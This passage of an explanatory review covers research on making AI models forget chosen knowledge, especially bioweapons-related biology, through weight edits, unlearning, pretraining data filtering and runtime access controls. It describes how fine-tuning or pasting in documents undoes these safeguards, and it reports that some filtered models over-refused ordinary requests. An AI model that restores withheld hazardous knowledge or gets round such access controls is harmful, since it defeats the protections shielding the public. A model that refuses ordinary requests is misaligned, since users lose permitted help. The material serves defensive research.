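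Both G and A break down into independent patterns (eigenvectors), each with a strength (an eigenvalue). Pairing a pattern from G with one from A gives one component of the weight matrix, and multiplying their strengths gives that component's curvature score. If G had patterns of strength 4 and 1, and A had patterns of strength 5 and 1, the four components would score 20, 5, 4 and 1. The researchers kept the highest-scoring components until these made up 60 percent of the total score, and set the rest to zero. In this example, they would keep only the component that scores 20, since the total is 30.

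They applied this edit to OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, changing two weight matrices in each of three late layers. The edit reduced the share of a set of memorised training passages that the model could continue exactly from 99.9 to 3.4 percent. For famous historical quotations, the share fell from 99.9 to 16.1 percent. A rival method, trained on examples of the text to forget, did nearly as well on the training passages (6.0 percent), but the model could still recite 60 percent of the quotations. The curvature edit did not need a list of what to forget, although the researchers used memorised passages to choose which layers to edit.

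The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens it is choosing among, rose from 19.0 to 22.8. The effect on other tasks varied widely.

| Kind of task | Test | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |
| Logic | Deducing the order of seven objects | 32.8% | 30.4% | 93% |
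| Open-book facts | Trivia, with the relevant article | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
| Open-book facts | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.3% | 85.4% | 99% |
| Closed-book facts | Trivia, from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
| Closed-book facts | Questions about less well-known subjects | 80.7% | 59.8% | 74% |
| Arithmetic | School word problems | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
| Arithmetic | Multi-step sums | 29.2% | 11.6% | 40% |

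The trivia results are encouraging for open-book use. The original model scored two points lower with the article than without it, but the edited model scored seven points higher with it, so the edited model could still use facts that it could no longer recall. The edited model's gain on true-or-false expressions is modest, because it answered only twelve more of the 250 questions correctly.

This edit removes whatever in the model only a few texts depend on, so it affects rare facts most. The model remained about as good at naming a country's largest city, but its accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78 percent. A developer can't use the edit to remove a chosen subject, because an obscure fact about steel would be as likely to disappear as an obscure fact about a virus.

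### What the loss of arithmetic means

In one of the school problems, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original and edited models both correctly worked out that Charleston has 80 and Toulouse has 160, and both wrote down the sum 20 + 80 + 160. The original model correctly answered 260, but the edited one answered 220.

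If reasoning means drawing correct new conclusions from given information, the edited model reasoned worse, because the problem supplied every number it needed. A model with this fault that checked bridge designs could choose the right formula for the stress in a plate and still pass a plate that was too thin. Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations. A model of this size may have memorised many small sums, or exact calculation may depend on specialised components that few other tasks use. If the second explanation is right, flat directions contain these components as well as memories, and no edit based on curvature alone could separate them.

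A calculator would have prevented the mistake about the sheep, because the edited model had already set up the calculation correctly. Other losses would be harder to repair this way. Scores fell from 62.4 to 39.6 percent on counting objects in a description, and from 70.8 to 62.4 percent on judging whether a set of directions leads back to the start. Both tasks require the model to keep track of quantities while it reads, before it has any arithmetic to give a calculator. Scores on computer science questions barely changed (26.1 percent before the edit and 26.3 after).

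Merullo and colleagues expect that some of the memories they removed could return with further training, as other researchers have found with similar methods.

### Memorised answers that depend on reasoning

An experiment with deliberately wrong answers shows how memory and reasoning can share the same mechanisms. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from scratch on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5 percent of which had wrong totals. Every digit of each wrong total was wrong, so a network could produce it only by memorising it.

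By step 4,000 of training, the network gave the true answer for almost all of these sums, although the training data never contained those answers. It began to reproduce the wrong answers in the training data only after step 5,000. By the end, it had memorised the wrong answers and still added new numbers almost perfectly.

The correct calculation continued inside the network even then. The researchers read off the network's provisional first digit after each layer. After the second-to-last layer, this digit was correct for about half of the corrupted sums and matched the memorised answer for about a tenth. After the last layer, it matched the memorised answer for nearly all of them.

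The training data gave 6108 instead of 7564 as the answer to 3536 + 4028. The neuron that contributed most to this error normally responded to totals in certain ranges, including 7,000 to 9,000. After the network memorised the wrong answer, the neuron kept this pattern, but its activity for this sum fell from 2.07 to 0.18. When the researchers restored the neurons' earlier activity, the network lost most of its memorised answers but could still add.

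Du and colleagues found a similar dependence in questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?". To work out the answer, a network must identify Adam's mentor, Drew, and then find Drew's crush. A network that has memorised a wrong answer could skip the middle step. But when the researchers erased the internal signal for Drew, the network also got worse at giving memorised answers, though less so than at giving correctly reasoned ones.

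These results suggest that the memories relied on the reasoning but the reasoning could work without them, as a developer who wants to remove knowledge would hope. Du and colleagues warn that an imprecise method could still damage the machinery that both use. The networks were also tiny, with four or eight layers, and a wrong sum is an unusual kind of memory because the network can calculate the right answer. It can't calculate the name of a company's chief executive from a rule, so it may store such facts differently.

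### Training a network to erase what it knows

An older idea is to make forgetting part of training. Edwards and Storkey (2016) described a version of it in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*. Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan without using their sex. The main network turns each application into an internal representation, a list of numbers. A second network, the adversary, tries to guess the applicant's sex from those numbers. Training improves the adversary's guesses, but it also adjusts the main network in the opposite direction, so that the guesses get worse. The main network minimises

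L = αC + βD + γE

where C is the error in reconstructing the application from the representation, D is how strongly the representation still depends on sex, and E is the error in predicting repayment. The numbers α, β and γ set how much each goal matters. Raising β erases more, possibly at the expense of the other two.

*Censoring out-of-domain representations*, a post from a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop, suggests extending this from one attribute to everything outside a system's job. A system might play text adventure games without understanding human psychology any better than a simple language model, or do chemistry in a sealed box while knowing almost nothing about the world outside. To preserve performance, training would erase out-of-domain knowledge only where it exceeded that of a simple model already known to be safe.

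Commenters on the post objected that the adversary needs a precise definition of what lies outside the job. Without one, the system will end up with the best solution that that adversary doesn't detect. One commenter preferred to erase everything except a permitted subject, but then somebody has to decide what the subject includes. For a bridge checker, it is unclear whether "bridges" includes the habits of the drivers who load them. The same commenter suggested testing erasure on a system that learns to translate between languages A and B, and between B and C. Such a system can often translate between A and C without further training, and the test would be whether erasure could prevent that.

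Even a single, well-defined attribute can be hard to erase. *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (2019) trained a new network to recover the attribute from the censored representation, and stronger censoring did not make recovery harder. The paper suggests that the simulated adversary used in censoring may overpower the rest of the training and so undermine the censoring. In its experiments, censored models either failed to learn their task or still leaked the information.

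Peng, Fang and Sun (2026), in *Digital Metabolism*, applied this kind of erasure to a language model, hoping to leave a "pure neural logic core". They used a model with half a billion weights and 15 well-known facts about which country a city is in. Training penalised the model for stating the correct country from memory and rewarded it for stating the correct country when the context contained the answer. An adversary tried to identify the fact from the model's activity at layer 20, and training adjusted the model so that the adversary would fail. A further penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour.

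The model stopped recalling the facts from memory but still answered every question when the facts were in its context. The adversary's accuracy fell from 93.3 percent to 6.7 percent, the one-in-15 rate expected by chance. A comparison model trained only to answer from context still recalled 95 percent of the facts from memory.

Peng and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect reasoning to survive. A gradient is the direction in which a change to the weights alters a loss fastest. For a small step along the gradient for facts,

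|change in reasoning loss| ≤ η · δ · ‖g_fact‖ · ‖g_logic‖ + terms of order η²

where η is the step size, g_fact and g_logic are the two gradients, and δ is the largest allowed size of the cosine of the angle between them. If they are at right angles, δ is zero, and a small step that changes the facts has almost no effect on reasoning. The researchers measured a cosine of about 0.11 between recalling facts and answering from a supplied passage. They did not measure it for mathematics. The guarantee also covers only one small step of an idealised update, and actual training takes many steps and pursues several goals at once.

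There is little evidence that the edited model could still reason as well as before, let alone better. Peng and colleagues show two school mathematics problems on which it began dividing its work into numbered steps, but the original model had already solved both, and they report no accuracy score. They acknowledge that the numbered steps could be a side effect of the training and that the facts might survive in other layers or in a form that their adversary couldn't detect. They also tried to remove only 15 facts, a very small part of what the model knows.

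### Unlearning in models that write out their reasoning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge. This is harder when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, because it may leave the forbidden information out of its answer but still mention it in the reasoning. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, studied this problem in models that take both text and images. They tried to make the models forget facts about particular people, such as where they live.

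If the secret is that a man lives in Japan, the word "Japan" in the reasoning is an explicit leak and "he lives in Tokyo" is an implicit one. The researchers averaged the rates of the two kinds of leak to get a leakage score. To measure damage, they had another AI model judge whether the reasoning on unrelated questions was still valid and supported by the evidence.

One model, Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, had a leakage score of 82.4 percent before unlearning. Seven existing methods lowered it only to between 66.2 and 76.8 percent. Methods that changed the weights also made the model reason worse on other questions. The method that disrupted the reasoning directly left the least leakage, but it often reduced the model's output to repeated words such as "wait".

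The proposed remedy, R-MUSE, leaves the weights alone and changes the model's internal activity while it runs. The researchers compare the activity when the model recalls a secret with the activity when it refuses, which gives a direction for forgetting. They also compare step-by-step solutions with direct answers, which gives a set of directions associated with reasoning. R-MUSE then calculates a push:

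push = (I − P) v vᵀ h

Here h is the model's current activity, v is the direction for forgetting, and v vᵀ h is the part of the activity that lies along v. P picks out the part in the reasoning directions, and I − P removes it. If the original push had a strength of 0.6 along a reasoning direction and 0.8 at right angles to it, only the 0.8 would remain. R-MUSE skips the push when a question appears unrelated to the secrets, and otherwise sets its strength according to how far the activity is from a refusal.

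R-MUSE reduced the leakage score to 48.2 percent. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the secrets fell from 60.7 to 32.5 percent, while accuracy on material the model was supposed to keep barely changed (54.1 to 54.0 percent). Without the component that protects reasoning, which also controls when the method intervenes, accuracy on the material to keep fell to 34.0 percent. Forgetting and reasoning therefore overlapped enough for a careless intervention to do serious harm, but the researchers could largely avoid that harm.

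Much of the secret information still leaked, however. R-MUSE also leaves the weights unchanged, so the knowledge stays in the model, and anyone who can run the model without the added software can get it back. R-MUSE may be useful to a company that runs the model on its own servers, but it offers little protection once the weights are public.

### Small reasoners with outside stores of facts

Some researchers have instead tried to build models that need less knowledge. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with one billion weights on 40 billion different tokens for about $1,500. The model passes its internal state through the same layers several times before producing each token, which gives it more computation without more weights.

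On a test of competition mathematics, HRM-Text scored 56.2 percent, against 40.0 for Olmo 3, a model with seven times as many weights and about a hundred times as much training text. On a broad test of academic knowledge, HRM-Text scored lower than Olmo 3, at 60.7 percent against 65.8. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that a compact model can learn to reason without memorising as many facts. They suggest connecting such a model to an outside store of facts, but have not yet built such a system.

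The training material probably explains much of the result. HRM-Text learned only from questions and instructions paired with answers, including large collections of mathematics problems. An ordinary network of the same size, trained in the same way, scored 48.4 percent on the competition problems, which is also higher than Olmo 3's score. The training material included rewritten Wikipedia articles, so the model still had considerable factual knowledge.

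Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did build the store in *Co-LMLM*. They had software mark the facts in the training text, such as dates and names, and left those words out of the loss, so training never rewarded the model for memorising them. The model instead learned to signal when it needed a fact. Software then uses the model's internal activity at that point to find the closest match in the store and inserts it into the text. The default store has about 240 million entries from Wikipedia. The table gives scores for models with 360 million weights.

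| Test | Ordinary model | Model with store | Same model, store switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| General trivia | 7.5 | 31.4 | 6.0 |
| Questions about less well-known subjects | 16.2 | 46.5 | 13.5 |
| Difficult factual questions | 0.3 | 21.2 | 0.7 |
| Completing factual statements | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
| Accuracy of written biographies | 10.0 | 34.2 | 18.7 |

Switching off the store removes most of the model's advantage, so much of its knowledge is outside the weights. Some remains in them, since the model still completes 27 percent of the factual statements. An operator can choose a fact for the model to forget and delete its entries from the store, whereas the curvature edit does not allow that choice. In a standard unlearning test, a statistical comparison could not distinguish the result from a model that had never learned the deleted facts, and the model's other abilities did not suffer.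 But the models are very small, and the tests for side effects covered language understanding, so they provide little evidence about whether such a model could plan or do mathematics.

Other designs give the model a separate store of facts without removing what it already knows. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) attaches an editable store to a finished model whose weights stay fixed, so new facts take effect without retraining. *KARLA* (2026) is for organisations that already have a database and want a model to answer from it. *Evolve* (2026) uses a model with 2 to 7 billion weights for language and logic, and instructs it to suppress its own factual knowledge and support each claim with a retrieved passage. These designs may make answers more accurate and easier to check, but the model still has its own knowledge, and an instruction to suppress that knowledge protects only as long as the model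 follows it.

### What the tests count as reasoning

Most of these experiments measure reasoning with short problems that contain everything needed to solve them, such as logic puzzles, school mathematics and questions about a passage. Li and colleagues measure whether each step follows from the evidence. None of the experiments tests long tasks, such as planning a construction project or diagnosing a patient over several visits. The largest model edited in any of them has about 7 billion weights. A larger model might keep its facts and skills further apart, or it might combine them in ways that a small one can't.

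The tests also count knowledge of methods as reasoning. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that collects procedures from earlier solutions and lets a model look them up while it works on a new problem. This improved results in mathematics, science and coding, so some of what looks like reasoning ability can be stored and retrieved. That complicates any plan to remove the facts and keep the reasoning, because a developer who kept every method would also keep laboratory protocols for making a virus more dangerous.

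Open-book tests give the model the right passage, so they don't test whether it can recognise that it needs one, as it must in ordinary work. Feldman and colleagues found that making their model look something up before it answered raised its scores by up to 9.3 points, because it often failed to search when it should have. An engineer checks the rules on fatigue because she knows that steel can crack after millions of small loads, each far below its strength. A model checking a bridge design might not look up those rules if it had never learned about fatigue.

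## Filtering the training data

Data filtering removes chosen material from the training data before the model learns from it, which avoids the difficulty of separating facts from skills in a finished model. The developer must decide in advance what the model should not know, and then train it from scratch.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered biology related to biological weapons out of the training data and released their code and models. Their work shows what each step of filtering involves.

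### From keyword list to trained model

The researchers started with 24,453 scientific papers on subjects such as how viruses become more infectious. The papers are fairly harmless and stand in for more dangerous material. A language model picked out specialist terms from 15,231 of them, then checked whether each term was relevant to biological risk. The researchers kept a term only if at least 40 percent of its occurrences in a labelled collection of biology papers were in the risky ones. This left 6,178 terms.

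Software then searched about 410 million web documents for these terms. It passed any document with fewer than two of them, about 92 percent of the total. A text search takes almost no computation compared with training a model.

A classifier can then examine the other 8 percent. The researchers trained this small language model on about 198,000 labelled documents to score how likely a text is to concern the risky subjects. They set the threshold so low that a score of just over 1 percent for any part of a document excluded the whole document.

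The strong filter skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more listed terms. It removed 8.4 percent of documents from the main phase of training and 9.4 percent from a final phase that uses higher-quality text. A weaker filter used the classifier in the final phase and removed 5.0 percent of documents there.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens of text. The filtered models went through some permitted text more than once, so that every model had the same amount of training. Each training run took about

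8.32 × 6.86 billion weights × 550 billion tokens ≈ 3.14 × 10²²

arithmetic operations. The most expensive version of the filter, which used the classifier in both phases, took 2.62 × 10²⁰, or 0.83 percent as many.

### Scores on the removed subject and on everything else

The main test came from WMDP, a public set of four-choice questions about weapons-related knowledge. A model can answer many of its biology questions without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent right, and three other language models all chose the correct answer to the same 405 of the 1,273 questions without seeing the question text. The researchers dropped those 405. They also ran a version that hid the options from the model. In that version, they calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer separately and counted the most probable one as its choice.

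| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weaker filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky biology, options visible | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Risky biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Academic knowledge | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Everyday physics | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| Last word of a passage | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| Plausible continuations | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

With the options hidden, the strong filter reduced the score to about the 25 percent expected by chance. The model still did better than chance when it could see the options, so it had either retained some knowledge or found clues in them that the researchers had missed.

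The average score on the four general tests fell only slightly with the strong filter, from 56.1 to 55.5 percent, and rose to 57.9 percent with the weaker one. Most of the rise came from predicting the last word of a passage, which is unlikely to have improved because the training data contained less virology. The rise may be due to chance differences between training runs, and if so, a real loss of a point or two would also be hard to detect. None of these tests requires a proof, a plan or a long calculation, so they give only indirect evidence that filtering preserves reasoning.

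### Anthropic's 33 percent

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that filtering reduced a model's performance on questions about these weapons by 33 percent. The score itself fell by only 2.9 points, from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. The larger figure comes from first subtracting the 25 percent that a model would get by guessing among four options:

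(30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model kept 67 percent of the unfiltered model's lead over chance, and so lost 33 percent of it.

Subtracting the score expected from chance is reasonable because lucky guesses don't show knowledge. If a model has learned a share *k* of the answers and picks randomly among four options for the rest, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. On that assumption, the unfiltered model had learned 11.6 percent of the answers and the filtered one 7.7 percent. But the unfiltered model had learned so few answers that filtering had little to remove. Each score also has a margin of error of 0.4 points, so if the two errors are independent, the reduction could easily be anywhere from 28 to 39 percent.

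The same calculation gives a larger effect for O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter. It reduced accuracy from 52.8 to 39.9 percent on all the biology questions, including those a model can answer without knowing biology, which removed 46 percent of the model's lead over chance.

Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in performance on general knowledge, prose, code, or ordinary chemistry and biology. Results for mathematics were noisier, and filtering helped at some thresholds and hurt at others. A clearer result for mathematics would have been useful because it is the closest of these tests to pure reasoning.

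### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or remove a whole document, even if only one sentence is about the unwanted subject. An article about growing vegetables in water, for example, may mention *E. coli* and salmonella in passing. Models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2 was trained on English documents but picked up some French from phrases quoted in them.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as the unwanted subject because the models they trained were too small to learn much about anything dangerous. They wanted to preserve the models' knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject. In one version, the model could read medical tokens but was not trained to predict them. In another, a blank placeholder replaced each medical token, so the model never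 saw it.

Rathi and Radford labelled the tokens with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. They found 600 features related to medicine and marked any token that strongly activated at least two of them. They also marked neighbouring tokens that activated one, to catch whole phrases such as "insert the catheter" and not only the last word. They then used these labels to train a classifier that takes much less compute to run, and applied it to the full training data.

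In models with 521 million weights, token filtering could reduce medical knowledge as much as document filtering while harming biology knowledge less. The largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, scored close to chance on two medical exams after filtering. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores but had no noticeable effect on other sciences or the humanities. When the researchers asked common health questions, one filtered model replied that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

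Rathi and Radford express the effect as a slowdown. With medical tokens replaced, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The researchers increased training text in proportion to the number of weights, so computing power grew roughly with the square of the number of weights. The unfiltered model in the first comparison would therefore have about 1/84 (1/√7,000) as many weights as the largest model, or some 21 million. That is smaller than any model they trained, so the figure of 7,000 is best taken as a rough order of magnitude.

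### Larger models

The slowdown increased with model size, and two later studies found similar trends. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) compared filtered and unfiltered language models with between 50 million and 5 billion weights. As the models grew, the gap between the filtered and unfiltered ones widened on the removed subjects and stayed small on the others.

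In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested models that learn to fill in missing parts of protein sequences, much as a language model learns to predict words. They removed viral proteins from the training data and measured how well each model ranked the effects of mutations. As model size increased from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the rank correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for models trained on unfiltered data and by 0.071 for those trained on filtered data. On other proteins, both improved by about 0.23.

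A larger filtered model can apply more of what it learns from permitted proteins to viral ones, so it still improves with size, though less than an unfiltered model does. A widening gap between the two therefore shows that filtering has a growing effect, even though the filtered model is becoming more capable. A developer worried about misuse needs to know both the size of the gap and how capable the filtered model is.

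The loss also varied widely between viruses. Filtering most reduced the model's ability to rank mutations in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but barely affected it in the family that includes influenza. The filter would therefore offer almost no protection against work on influenza, despite the drop in the average.

Even the largest language model in these experiments, with 6.9 billion weights, is small compared with leading commercial systems. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from a few documents that the filter missed.

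### Classifier errors and useful knowledge

Even in small models, a few missed documents make filtering less effective. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent a model from learning Spanish by removing Spanish children's stories from a bilingual collection. The model's predictions of Spanish text quickly improved when the filter missed even a few of the stories.

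A filter can miss many documents even when its error rate is low. Suppose that 1 percent of 410 million documents concern a dangerous subject and a filter catches 98 percent of those. About 82,000 would remain, more than three times the number of papers in O'Brien and colleagues' risky collection. Many might mention the subject only in passing, but nobody would know which ones.

Testing a classifier is also difficult. Chen and colleagues compared several on texts that a language model had written for the purpose. The best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions about what to flag. It was too expensive to run on all the training data, so they combined it with a cheaper classifier that had learned from labelled examples. The combination slightly raised the trained model's score on weapons questions, and the cheaper classifier worked better alone. Chen and colleagues suspect that real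 documents differed too much from the synthetic ones.

A developer who removes more text misses fewer risky documents but also discards more harmless ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested their keyword list on a collection in which about a third of the documents were risky. It flagged 98 percent of the risky documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were risky. On the open web, the share of flagged documents that are risky is probably lower. When the classifier removed only documents that scored at least 0.5, it removed 0.94 percent of the web documents, about a ninth of what the strong filter removed. The classifier therefore rated most of what the strong filter discarded as more likely to be harmless than risky.

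The listed terms include "inactivated vaccine" and "memory B cells", so the strong filter would remove a web page that used both to explain how a flu vaccine works. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) points out that dangerous and harmless knowledge share concepts and causal explanations as well as vocabulary. It proposes putting a marker before hazardous sentences instead of deleting them, so the model still learns the science and can learn which requests to refuse. The model stays more useful this way, but the knowledge remains in its weights, where an attacker may be able to reach it.

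Overlap can also make a filter less effective. Roland and colleagues removed all stories about a deadline or time limit from a collection of children's stories. A model trained on the remaining stories still predicted such stories as well as an ordinary model that had completed 65 percent of its training, because it had learned most of what it needed to predict them from the other stories.

Shilov and colleagues suggest reserving some of a model's weights for the unwanted subject. Documents that the classifier confidently identifies as being about that subject change only the reserved weights, which the developer sets to zero after training. Documents that the classifier misses also tend to change mainly these weights, so errors do less damage than in ordinary filtering. In a test on Wikipedia, this method removed knowledge of biology with less harm to knowledge of other subjects than filtering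 did, but training needed about 6 percent more computing power to reach the same general performance.

Roland and colleagues developed the idea into removable modules, which could give different users different knowledge. At each layer that has modules,

output = core + *m*₁ × virology + *m*₂ × cybersecurity + …

where each *m* is 1 if the developer switches that module on and 0 otherwise. Virology texts always train the virology module but train the core only part of the time. One training run can then supply a version with virology for a vaccine laboratory and one without it for the public. In their main experiments, switching off a module removed a subject about as well as filtering did. The method still depends on someone deciding which texts count as virology and which users should have access to them.

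### Undoing the filter by retraining

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune it on the material that was filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues tested how well filtering withstands this by training their models on the risky papers for about 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. Filtering resisted this training more than ten times longer than the safeguards they had added to finished models. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the filtered models' knowledge of risky biology, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of chosen subjects.

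This is a large improvement on earlier safeguards but still a small obstacle. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the full 10,000 steps would cost about $50 in computing time. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 steps could easily run thousands, but they expect good training material to be harder to obtain. Creating the WMDP collections and tests cost more than $200,000, although an attacker who only wanted to train a model might not need all of them.

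Resistance varied widely across later experiments. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical 20 percent of their training text and then fine-tuned the models on medical papers.

| Experiment | Model | Measure of recovery | Retraining needed after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Language, 6.9 billion weights | Questions on risky biology | Up to 305 million tokens |
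| Shilov and colleagues | Language, 254 million weights | Predicting biology text | 85 to 92 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Language, 1 billion weights | Predicting medical papers | 0.1 million tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Protein, 3 billion weights | Predicting viral proteins | $47 to $79 of computing time |

The 0.1 million tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, about the length of a novel, are too little text to teach a model medicine. But the filtered model only had to match an unfiltered model that had learned mostly from web pages and had no extra training on medical papers. A few papers may have been enough to teach the filtered model their style and common vocabulary. A model that predicts medical text well may still answer medical questions poorly, so how durable a filter appears depends heavily on the test.

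Glarou and Jaggi also tried to make the filter harder to undo. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. In the largest model, this raised the number of tokens needed for recovery about 20-fold, from 0.10 million to 2.09 million. Performance on other subjects fell only slightly, but performance on biology fell somewhat more than with filtering alone. O'Brien and colleagues tried training filtered models on false information about the risky subjects, but this often made the models better at the test questions, perhaps because even false biology familiarised them with the subject.

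How easily retraining undoes filtering may also depend on model size. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered language models needed a smaller share of their original training effort to recover the filtered capability, while Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite for predicting viral proteins.

### Supplying the missing facts in the context

Retraining is unnecessary if someone can give the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on summaries of risky biology papers, then asked each question with and without the relevant summary in the context. The filtered models did well when they had the summary. Filtering had removed the facts but left the ability to read and use them, as a developer who wants to preserve reasoning would hope.

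Circuit breaking prevented the models from using the summaries, and combining it with filtering gave better protection than either alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also supplied the facts.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little danger by finding information through search, because a person could run the same search. This argument is convincing when the answer is a single sentence in a summary, but less so when the information is scattered across 30 technical papers that a novice can find but not understand. A model that reasons well could interpret the papers, notice contradictions between them and adapt a method to the available equipment.

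Filtering facts out of the training data can give much less protection when the model reasons well, because users can supply documents that contain the missing facts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task depends on 20 such facts. A model that applies each fact correctly 90 percent of the time would get all 20 right with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. At 99 percent per fact, the probability would be 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent.

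The open-book questions don't test this kind of work, because the answer to each is in one short passage. A filtered model might do worse on a long task if it lacked the background to understand the papers. Rathi and Radford add that a model without the knowledge would have to reason at length about the subject, which would give a monitoring system more text to spot a dangerous request in. This could help a company that runs the model on its own servers, but not one that has published the weights.

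A filtered model can still use information it is given after training, which can be useful to a company that controls access. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving the model a database of sensitive biology only when it works with trusted users. A vaccine researcher could then use that knowledge while the public version remained without it. This works only if the company can also stop other users from pasting in the same papers or having the model look them up.

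### Behaviour that filtering does not prevent

Filtering has worked much less well against toxic language and willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which models trained on less harmful text were sometimes easier to trick into misbehaving, even after safety training. They suggest that developers can filter out a precise fact, such as which mutation changes a virus, because it comes from few documents. A general tendency, such as rudeness or obeying any request, doesn't depend on precise knowledge, and a model may need examples of bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it.

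This explanation fits Tice and colleagues' finding that adding examples of well-behaved AI systems worked better than filtering out discussion of AI. If manipulativeness is a general tendency of this kind, the explanation also counts against Skladany's plan to remove psychology research.

A model can still learn to refuse questions about a subject that was filtered from its training data. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer other requests normally. The model trained with medical tokens replaced refused about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other requests. The model trained with document filtering had trouble telling health questions from other requests and refused many ordinary requests too. Even token-filtered models had difficulty telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer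 who wants a model to answer questions about one but refuse questions about the other might therefore do better to leave both in the training data.

### What developers disclose

Several leading developers said in 2025 that they filtered training data for harmful content, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none said precisely what they removed, how much, how, or with what effect. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 mentions "rigorous filtering", measures to reduce personal information, and classifiers that help keep out harmful material such as sexual content involving minors, but the passage gives no amounts or test results.

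The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for personal data, sexually explicit material and duplicate text. It defers detection tailored to individual harms until future training. Developers of biological models have used more specific filters. According to Maiwald and colleagues, Evo 2's training data excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants, and ESM3-open's excluded a large set of viral proteins.

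Developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason they can safely publish a model's weights, as the UK's AI Security Institute notes in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). To judge such a claim, an outsider would need to know how the model scores on the removed subject and how much retraining would restore the knowledge, which a company doesn't reveal by saying only that it filtered its data.

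Secrecy also makes it harder to notice filtering for other purposes. *Position* (2026), a paper on how governments or companies could use alignment methods for censorship, observes that a keyword filter can remove mentions of a historical event, and better classifiers can remove a viewpoint. Filtering a public dataset can also affect models that other developers train on it, without their knowledge.

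## Limiting what a running system can look up, observe and remember

A model trained on filtered data can regain the missing facts from documents placed in its context. Developers who want to withhold those facts therefore also have to control what reaches the model in use. Such controls also work on unfiltered models, and operators can change them between tasks without retraining. They can't remove knowledge learned in training, so they mostly limit access to recent events, private files, live readings and details of a user's life.

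### The controls and what each one costs

A system without retrieval works only from its weights and what the user supplies. It can't look up recent or obscure facts, or check its memory against a source. If it checks bridge designs, for example, it can't fetch the current design code, so the engineer has to paste it in. She also has to choose which documents to include, and may leave out the rules on fatigue because she hasn't thought of it.

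A stored copy of the web restores much of this. The operator saves a large number of pages, and software answers the system's searches from them. The queries never reach an outside server, so the system can't use them to send a message out, buy anything or post a comment. It also can't use live services such as booking systems, or see pages that nobody saved and changes made after the copying date. If 1 percent of the pages relevant to a job change each week, about 59 percent (0.99⁵²) will still be accurate after a year.

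Task-specific permissions give a system access to only the files and tools that a job requires. The bridge checker might be able to read the drawings and the design code but not the engineer's email. It would then miss relevant information that nobody expected to be there, such as a message in which the contractor mentions that the delivered steel was thinner than ordered. An operator can let the system ask for more access, but a person who sees a hundred requests a day may start approving them unread. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be risky together. For example, a system that can read private files and search the live web can reveal the files' contents in its search queries.

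An operator can also delay information, so that the system sees it only after a fixed interval. This would hinder a system that was trying to follow someone's movements or profit from a market panic. The cost depends on how fast the information loses its value. If the value halves every *h* days, a delay of *d* days leaves a share of

2^(−*d*/*h*)

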